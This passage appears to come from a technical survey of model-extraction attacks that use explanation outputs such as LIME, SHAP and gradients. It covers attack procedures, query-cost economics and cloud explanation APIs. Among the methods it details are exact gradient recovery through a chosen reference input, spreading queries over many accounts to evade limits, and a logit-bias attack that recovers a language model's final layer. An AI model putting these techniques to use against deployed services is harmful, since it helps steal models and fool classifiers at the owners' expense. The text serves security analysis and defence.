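The weights in the last step are less local than LIME's name (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) suggests. By default, an artificial input with m of its d features outside the customer's bins gets the weight exp(−m/(1.5d)), so an input that matches none of the customer's bins still gets 51% of the weight of one that matches them all.

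Two customers whose features fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier paper by the same two authors, points out that binning also breaks the obvious link between LIME and the gradient. The gradient attacks on ReLU networks therefore can't use default LIME explanations in place of gradients.

The coefficients still contain precise information about simple models. For a linear model and many artificial inputs, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficient of feature i approaches

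w_i × (mean of the customer's bin − average of the other bins' means)

where the means are those of the values LIME draws. Take the earlier credit model, whose weight on debts is 0.8 per $10,000, and suppose the lender explains the log-odds. If the four bins have means of 1, 2, 4 and 10, a customer in the second bin gets 0.8 × (2 − 5) = −2.4. An attacker who knew the means could divide −2.4 by −3 and recover the weight of 0.8.

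### Choosing queries with AUTOLYCUS

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2024), in *AUTOLYCUS*, don't solve for weights. Their attacker starts with a few real examples, one per class for LIME or five per class for SHAP, and then works outwards from them:

1. Query an example and receive its label and explanation.
2. Pick the three features that the explanation ranks highest.
3. For each of them, create two new inputs, one with a lower value and one with a higher value. With LIME, the new values lie just outside the range named in the explanation. SHAP names no range, so the attacker moves up and down by a step based on the feature's spread in their own data.
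4. Add the new inputs to the queue, and continue until the query budget runs out.

In the credit example, the attacker would use the LIME explanation to choose debts just below $15,000 and just above $30,000 to try. Finally, the attacker trains a model of the same type as the target on all the collected answers.

The attack's six data sets include crop, census-income, breast-cancer, nursery-school and mushroom data. It targets models that people can inspect, such as decision trees, logistic regression, naive Bayes (which combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent) and k-nearest neighbours (which takes a vote among the most similar training examples). In their later survey, Oksuz and colleagues report that in favourable cases the attack produced very similar copies with few queries. Their main example is a logistic model of breast-cancer data, which took 100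 queries to copy.

They add that this figure can't be compared directly with equation solving, because the earlier study gives no query count for that data set. The formula from the section on linear models allows a rough comparison. The data have 30 features, so 31 precise scores would recover the model exactly. With labels alone, the search would take about 1,550 queries at the rate Tramèr and colleagues measured. AUTOLYCUS needs only labels and explanations, so it falls between the two.

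The attack had trouble with complex trees, which required more varied starting data, and it failed on images when the explanation scored individual pixels. Changing a single pixel probably affects the model's output too little to reveal much. Gradient matching avoids this problem because the attacker trains the copy on all the derivatives at once.

### Testing the ranking and the ranges separately

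AUTOLYCUS combines a search procedure with a ranking of the features and, from LIME, the edges of the bins. In November 2026, Magara, Zhang and colleagues published *Cutpurse*, which tests each of these separately. They used six data sets and five model types, the four above plus random forests, which combine many decision trees. For each of the 30 combinations, they trained ten targets on different splits of the data and measured the copy's fidelity.

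They first replaced the ranking with a random choice of features and left everything else unchanged. On average, fidelity was 0.16 percentage points lower with the SHAP ranking than with random features, and 0.64 points lower with the LIME ranking. Both differences are well within the margin of error.

The averages include both large gains and large losses. On the mushroom data, SHAP's ranking raised fidelity by 9.8 points for decision trees and lowered it by 11.2 points for logistic regression. LIME's ranking also raised fidelity on that data, by 5.3 points for decision trees and 7.7 points for random forests, so the gain for tree-based models may be real. A tree can ignore many of the 21 mushroom features, and an attacker who chooses features at random may waste queries on them. But Magara and colleagues found no general rule for predicting which targets would benefit.

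The bin edges made a much clearer difference. The comparison attacker changed the same features but moved them one unit from their current values instead of one unit beyond the edges. Using the edges raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by as much as 40.9 points, for logistic regression on the crop data. This is probably because one unit can be tiny compared with a feature's range, while stepping past an edge takes the query into another quarter of the data.

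These edges, however, are the quartiles of the background data, so they would be the same if the lender replaced its model with a different one. An attacker with similar data can calculate their own.

Magara and colleagues tested this on the 12 combinations where LIME's edges had clearly helped. Edges calculated from the attacker's data worked slightly better than the service's, by 0.7 points on average. Because the service's edges had already done well on these combinations, the choice should, if anything, have favoured the service, which strengthens the result.

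The attacker needs very little data for this. On the crop data, edges from one example of each of the 17 crops raised the logistic copy's fidelity by 40.7 points, almost as much as the service's edges did. Pendigits, a set of pen-written digits, required more examples. The logistic copy gained 12.9 points with one example per class and 15.4 with two, compared with 18.6 with the service's edges.

The service's edges help more when the attacker's data leave out many classes. When the attacker had examples of only six of the 17 crops or four of the ten digits, copies made with the service's edges had 5.4 points higher fidelity than copies made with the attacker's own edges. Even then, the attacker's own edges raised fidelity by 20.4 points over using none. In this case, the explanation supplies information about the background data, which helps the attacker place queries in regions their own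 examples don't cover.

LIME can also use labels to choose its bins, by fitting a small decision tree to each feature. If those labels came from the target's predictions, the bins could depend on the target. In seven comparisons, an attacker who used the target's labels for two starting examples per class gained about as much from their own bins as from the service's, with results between 3.7 points lower and 2.7 points higher.

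### An attack that requests no explanations

The Cutpurse attack uses the attacker's own edges and chooses features at random. It adds two searches that need only predictions. The first creates up to 15 new inputs by mixing or altering the feature values of known examples, selecting ones that differ from those already collected but stay reasonably close to real data. The second takes up to ten pairs of examples with different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between the two examples in each pair, which places queries near the decision boundary.

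Magara and colleagues compared five attackers with the same query budget, using LIME where the attacker received explanations:

| Attacker | Features to change | New values | Average fidelity | Crop data, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Random | Steps from the current value | 68.8% | 38.9% |
| Ranking only | LIME's ranking | Steps from the current value | 69.6% | 39.5% |
| AUTOLYCUS | LIME's ranking | Service's bin edges | 76.3% | 80.4% |
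| Own edges | Random | Attacker's bin edges | 76.8% | 82.3% |
| Cutpurse | Random, plus the two searches | Attacker's bin edges | 80.1% | 91.6% |

On the four data sets with continuous features, Cutpurse beat AUTOLYCUS by an average of 6.93 points (7.0 in the paper's abstract). It beat the attacker who received only LIME's ranking by 16.3 points. A service that returned LIME's weights but withheld the ranges would therefore keep AUTOLYCUS from working well but give little protection against an attacker who adapts.

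On the two data sets with only categorical features, Cutpurse did 2.5 points worse than AUTOLYCUS. The software had turned the categories into numbers, so their quartiles depended on an arbitrary order. Cutpurse can also fall behind when it is limited to 100 queries, because its extra searches use more than half of them.

The rerun's results for AUTOLYCUS on the breast-cancer data were also less favourable. With 100 queries and LIME, the logistic copies had an average fidelity of 62.6%, compared with 68.9% for the attacker with no explanation. The original study attacked a single trained target and varied only the starting examples, while the rerun averaged over ten targets. Its test sets had only 85 examples each, so one disagreement changes fidelity by 1.2 points and small differences mean little.

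Cutpurse assumes that the attacker has some realistic examples, that the service returns class probabilities, and that the copy is the same type of model as the target. The experiments cover the default versions of LIME and SHAP on small tabular models, but not neural networks, inputs with very many features, or attackers without data. Magara and colleagues say their results don't show that explanations are harmless in general.

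### Measuring what the explanation adds

The same three researchers who developed AUTOLYCUS proposed a stricter test in their September 2026 survey. Oksuz and colleagues define the marginal leakage from an explanation as the attack's success with the explanation minus the same attacker's success without it:

contribution = M(predictions and explanations) − M(predictions only)

Here M is a measure of success, such as fidelity. Both attackers must have the same query budget, knowledge and data. A study can also fix the fidelity and compare how many queries each attacker needs.

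The success of an attack that uses explanations does not prove that the explanations helped. The survey gives an example from membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a record was in the training data. One strong attack used explanations to choose which parts of an image to alter, but a version without explanations also beat older attacks by a wide margin. Much of the improvement therefore came from the new way of making queries.

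LIME's measured contribution in the table of five attackers depends heavily on the baseline. LIME adds 7.5 points of fidelity compared with the attacker who has no explanation, but −0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, compared with the attacker who calculates their own edges. The second comparison is more informative for a service deciding whether to release explanations, since a real attacker who loses access to the service's edges can calculate some.

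Cutpurse's 7-point lead over AUTOLYCUS shows mainly that Cutpurse is a better attack, because its two extra searches could also help an attacker who receives explanations. The comparison between AUTOLYCUS and the attacker with their own edges is better evidence about the explanations, because both use the same search procedure.

Even the best attacker in the table is far from optimal for logistic models. The service in these experiments returns class probabilities. If the crop classifier is a softmax model, an attacker can recover it exactly by solving equations from eight precise answers, because it has seven features. Cutpurse used up to 1,000 queries and reached 91.6%. A fair estimate of the risk that explanations add for such a model would use equation solving as the baseline, which leaves almost nothing for them to improve.

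How a study counts queries can also affect the result. A customer makes one request for a LIME explanation, but the service may run the model 5,000 times to answer it. Oksuz and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state whether they count requests or model runs. Magara and colleagues count an explanation and its prediction as one query, so explanations did not add to AUTOLYCUS's query count, yet it still did no better than the attacker with their own edges.

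### Why exact recovery from SHAP still works

AUTOLYCUS uses SHAP values only to rank the features, so none of this conflicts with the exact recovery of additive models from those values. If the credit model's SHAP values were 0.5 for income, −0.8 for debts and 0.6 for missed payments, AUTOLYCUS would keep only their order by magnitude, which is debts, missed payments, income. Three features have only six possible orders, so countless different models would give the same ranking. An attacker who keeps the values can solve for all three weights with one more query.

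An attacker who knows the bin means can also use Garreau and von Luxburg's formula to turn each LIME coefficient into an equation for a weight of a linear model. *Cutpurse* doesn't test this or other uses of the numbers, such as deciding from their size how far to move a feature.

Even a ranking can be more useful for choosing queries than as a training target. AUTOLYCUS uses the ranking to choose queries and then trains the copy on labels alone, whereas in the attack on graph networks by Ma and colleagues, the ranking was part of what the copy had to learn.

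## What explanations do to the cost of copying a model

The cost of copying a model has two parts:

total cost = queries × price per query + computing

Computing is the attacker's own work, such as solving equations or training the copy. Explanations mainly change the query bill. Suppose an attacker needs N predictions to copy a model, but only N/r queries if each one also returns an explanation. If a prediction costs p and an explained prediction costs e, the explanations lower the bill whenever

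(N/r) × e < N × p, or e < r × p

A seller would have to charge r times as much for an explained prediction as for a plain one to cancel the saving. With r = 10, a one-cent prediction would have to cost ten cents with its explanation.

### The break-even premium

The following values of r come from the earlier sections and assume that the service returns raw gradients.

| Target | Type of copy | r | Break-even premium |
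|---|---|---|---|
| Credit model, 3 features | Exact | 4 | 300% |
| Two-class logistic model, 784 features | Exact | 785 | 78,400% |
| Two-layer ReLU network, 784 features and 100 hidden units | Exact | 32 | 3,100% |
| Two-layer ReLU network, MNIST | Trained | About 100 | 9,900% |
| Small convolutional networks, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Trained | About 100 | 9,900% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Trained, 75% accurate | About 10 | 900% |

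Few honest customers would pay 785 times the normal price for an explanation, so pricing can't protect a logistic model with many features. But an explanation doesn't save the attacker much money on such a model, because the 785 scores cost 79 cents at $1 per 1,000 predictions. That rate is within the range in Google Cloud's *Agent Platform pricing*, which starts at $0.20 per 1,000 for one type of forecast and $5 for another.

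The value of r is a poor guide to how much money an explanation saves. At the same price, gradients save about $162 on the two-layer network, where r is 32. They save up to $17,500 on the CIFAR-10 attack in *MEGEX*, which generates its own images, if they reduce the number of queries from 20 million to 2.5 million. For that attack, r is at most 8 and probably less.

An attacker can also buy explanations for only some queries. In each round of *MEGEX*, the attacker sends one batch of images to train the generator and five to train the copy, and only the first batch needs gradients. The older attack sends seven batches per round, because estimating the gradient takes an extra query per generated image. The two attacks therefore cost the same when an explained query costs twice as much as a plain one. If all six *MEGEX* batches needed explanations, the break-even premium would be only 17%.

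If exact gradients also cut the total number of queries 8-fold, the attacker needs about 417,000 queries with explanations and 2.1 million without. The attacker then breaks even when a query with an explanation is priced at 43 times a plain prediction. A seller who looked only at the total number of queries would put the break-even price at 8 times and charge too little.

### The $2,100 estimate

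Quan and colleagues calculate the saving for a CIFAR-10 classifier. At $0.25 each, the 10,000 queries needed without explanations cost $2,500 and the 1,600 needed with gradients cost $400, a saving of $2,100. This assumes that explanations add nothing to the price of a query. The saving would disappear if a query with an explanation cost about $1.56, which is 6.25 times the price without one.

The estimate depends heavily on the $0.25 price, for which Quan and colleagues cite the pricing page of Clarifai, an AI platform. Google Cloud charges a model's owner $1.375 an hour to run an image classifier built with its AutoML tool, so $0.25 pays for about 11 minutes. If the classifier handled one image per second, 10,000 predictions would take 2.8 hours and cost the owner $3.82. Cutting the number of predictions to 1,600 would save $3.21.

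The owner can charge customers far more than this, and has to cover idle hours, which Google Cloud also bills for. The attacker's saving therefore depends on how much the owner charges above the cost of computing, and using $0.25 for every service would overstate it.

### Who pays for the computation

An explained prediction counts as one query, but the server may have to run the model many times to produce it. Google Cloud suggests 50 steps for integrated gradients and 25 random feature orders for sampled Shapley, its method of estimating Shapley values, which runs the model each time a feature is switched in. The table gives the approximate work per answer, counting a gradient as two runs because it takes a forward and a backward pass through the network.

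| Explanation | Model runs per answer |
|---|---|
| Raw gradient of one output | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 100 |
| Sampled Shapley, 25 orders, 20 features | 480 |
| LIME for tables, default settings | 5,000 |

If the seller charges a flat price per call, the attacker doesn't pay for the extra model runs that explanations require. Copying the additive model with 20 features and 50 points on each curve takes 981 scores or 50 SHAP explanations. With sampled Shapley at the suggested setting, the server would run the model about 24,000 times to produce those 50 explanations. The attacker would pay 95% less than for the score attack, while the seller would run the model about 24 times as often.

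LIME can make the difference even larger. Quan and colleagues found that LIME explanations cut the attacker's queries on MNIST by about 90%, to 1,000. If each explanation takes 1,000 model runs, the service runs the model a million times to produce those explanations, while the attacker makes about 9,000 fewer queries.

Charging by computing time would remove some of these savings. An attacker copying ResNet-18 with raw gradients would pay for two runs per query but need a tenth as many queries, so the bill would still fall by 80%. With integrated gradients at 50 steps, the same attacker would pay ten times what predictions alone would cost, even if those explanations were as useful as raw gradients.

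Google Cloud charges for explanations by computing time, at the same rate as for predictions, and warns that heavy use may start extra machines. It bills the model's owner, so a customer who pays the owner a flat fee per call pays nothing more for the extra runs an explanation needs.

### What the cloud platforms return

Researchers who publish attacks usually assume that any customer can request an explanation. But Oksuz and colleagues note in their *AUTOLYCUS* paper that cloud platforms design most of their explanation tools for model developers. Outsiders get explanations only if the model's owner chooses to offer them.

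Google Cloud offers sampled Shapley, integrated gradients and XRAI. *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* describes the results as a numerical score for each feature of tabular data and an overlay on the picture for images. The scores come in Google Cloud's general-purpose data format, which can hold about 16 significant digits, but a model that computes in single precision supplies only about seven. The owner decides who can call the model. *使用 IAM 控制代理平台访问权限*, a guide to access control, lists a separate permission for requesting explanations, so the owner can let customers request predictions but not explanations.

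A caller who does have this permission can also override the reference input and the number of steps, though not the explanation method, according to Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for explanation requests. This makes it much easier to recover gradients from a ReLU network, because the attacker can place the reference input so close to the query that both lie in the same cell. Dividing each feature's contribution by the difference between its values in the two inputs then gives the exact gradient.

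Take the earlier network with biases:

f(x) = 2 max(x₁ + x₂ − 3, 0) − max(x₁ − 1, 0)

With a reference input of zero, the attacker needed two queries to find the gradient at (4, 2). With a reference input of (3.9, 1.9), a single query returns contributions of 0.1 and 0.2. Each coordinate of the input differs from the reference by 0.1, so dividing both contributions by 0.1 gives the correct gradient, (1, 2).

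Sampled Shapley gives the same answer if every mixture of the two points also lies in that cell, because the network is linear there. An attacker who can choose the reference input could therefore run the gradient search on a service that returns only Shapley values, but not if the background data is fixed. The two points must be far enough apart that rounding doesn't obscure the contributions. The model's owner can prevent the attack by passing on customers' inputs but not their explanation settings.

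Google Cloud stopped adding features to this service in March 2026 and recommends the open-source versions of SHAP and LIME instead. Owners who switch to them will run the explanations themselves and decide which settings customers can change.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has offered explanations on live models since October 2022, according to its *Amazon SageMaker Clarify now can provide near real-time explanations for ML predictions* (2022). The owner turns on SHAP explanations when setting up the endpoint, the address that receives queries. The endpoint then returns predictions and explanations together in a structured text file, according to AWS's *Invoke the endpoint*. The owner can also set a rule for which records to explain. A lender could explain only refusals, for example, and an attacker would then get explanations only by submitting applications that the model refuses.

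AWS gives an example with four numerical features and a SHAP reference input of zero, which it describes as suitable for demonstration only. If the model were linear, one query whose feature values are all nonzero would be enough to recover the whole model, while an attacker without explanations would need five queries.

For its Azure dashboard, Microsoft trains a set of decision trees to imitate the model's predictions and calculates SHAP values for the trees instead of the original model. These values don't give exact equations for the original model's weights, and the trees' gradients are zero almost everywhere. An attacker who reconstructed the trees could match the original only as well as the trees do. The dashboard is a tool for data scientists, but an older Azure toolkit let owners deploy an explainer alongside the model, according to Microsoft's *Use the Python interpretability package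 to explain ML models & predictions (preview)*.

### Limits on queries and answers

A limit on the number of queries works only against attacks that need many. Suppose a service allows each account 1,000 queries a day:

| Attack | Without gradients | With gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic model, 784 features | 785 queries, 1 day | 1 query |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 1,000 queries, 1 day | 10 queries |
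| Two-layer ReLU network, exact | 167,000 queries, 167 days | 5,200 queries, 6 days |
| Data-free attack, CIFAR-10 | 20 million queries, 55 years | 2.5 million queries, 7 years |

A limit low enough to stop the first two gradient attacks would also stop ordinary customers. The same limit makes the data-free attack impractical from one account, even with gradients. But the campaigns against Anthropic's Claude models used about 24,000 accounts. Split across that many accounts, 20 million queries come to about 830 each, which fits within one day's limit. To stop this, the service would have to recognise that the accounts belong together.

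Customers can also pool explanations they received legitimately. If a lender uses a linear model and gives each applicant SHAP values, two applicants who differ in every feature can combine their answers to recover the model. A limit of one query per person would not prevent this. Oksuz and colleagues similarly note that limiting queries is not the main defence against attacks on personal data that use shared or stolen explanations. They also note that turning off explanations doesn't stop attackers who derive their own from predictions, though this takes extra queries.

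Limiting what an API returns can work better than limiting the number of queries, and language-model companies have done this after an attack that used no explanations. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, and the final layer calculates these scores from a much shorter list of numbers, 1,024 in ada's case. Across many prompts, the scores therefore vary in only 1,024 independent directions, which reveal the layer's weights up to a linear transformation. The APIs returned probabilities for only a few top tokens, but they let callers raise any token's score, so an attacker could push each token into the top few and work out its original score. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the researchers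 found the length of the list for under $200 and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the probabilities alone might not have been enough, because the researchers also developed a version that needs only the ability to adjust scores. The attack recovers only one layer, which is far from a working copy of the model.

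### When training a new model is cheaper

For large image classifiers, an attacker may save little by using explanations and still end up with a poor copy. Gradients helped very little when a ResNet-18 was trained to copy a VGG11, and on chest X-rays they made the copy worse. Quan and colleagues calculated a saving of $2,100, but for a CIFAR-10 copy whose accuracy is 25 points below the target's.

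At $1 per 1,000 queries, the 20 million queries in the *MEGEX* attack would cost $20,000, even if the explanations were free. The copy would be about three percentage points less accurate than its conventionally trained target. An attacker with suitable labelled data could instead spend the $20,000 on about 5,800 hours of image-model training, at Google Cloud's AutoML rate of $3.465 an hour.

The attack saves only the cost of collecting and labelling data. It doesn't save computing, because five-sixths of the 20 million queries go into training the copy, the equivalent of more than 300 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and the attacker also has to train the generator. The queries cost $20,000, or $0.40 for each of the 50,000 images. If the attacker can obtain labelled images for less than that, training a new model is cheaper and probably gives a better result. The less accurate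 copy from 2.5 million queries would cost $2,500, which lowers the threshold to $0.05 per image. Medical scans that need a specialist's diagnosis could easily cost more than either figure.

A newly trained model is less useful for fooling the target, but an attacker who wants to do that may not need a copy. Quan and colleagues used explanations directly to find small changes that make a ResNet-50 misclassify photographs. The attacker tried random changes, favouring the direction of the returned gradient, and used the target's scores to choose the next step. With gradients, the attack fooled the model on 76.7% of the images using 1,000 queries, compared with 20% after 8,000 queries without explanations. An explanation can therefore make a large model much easier to fool even when it does little to make the model easier to copy.
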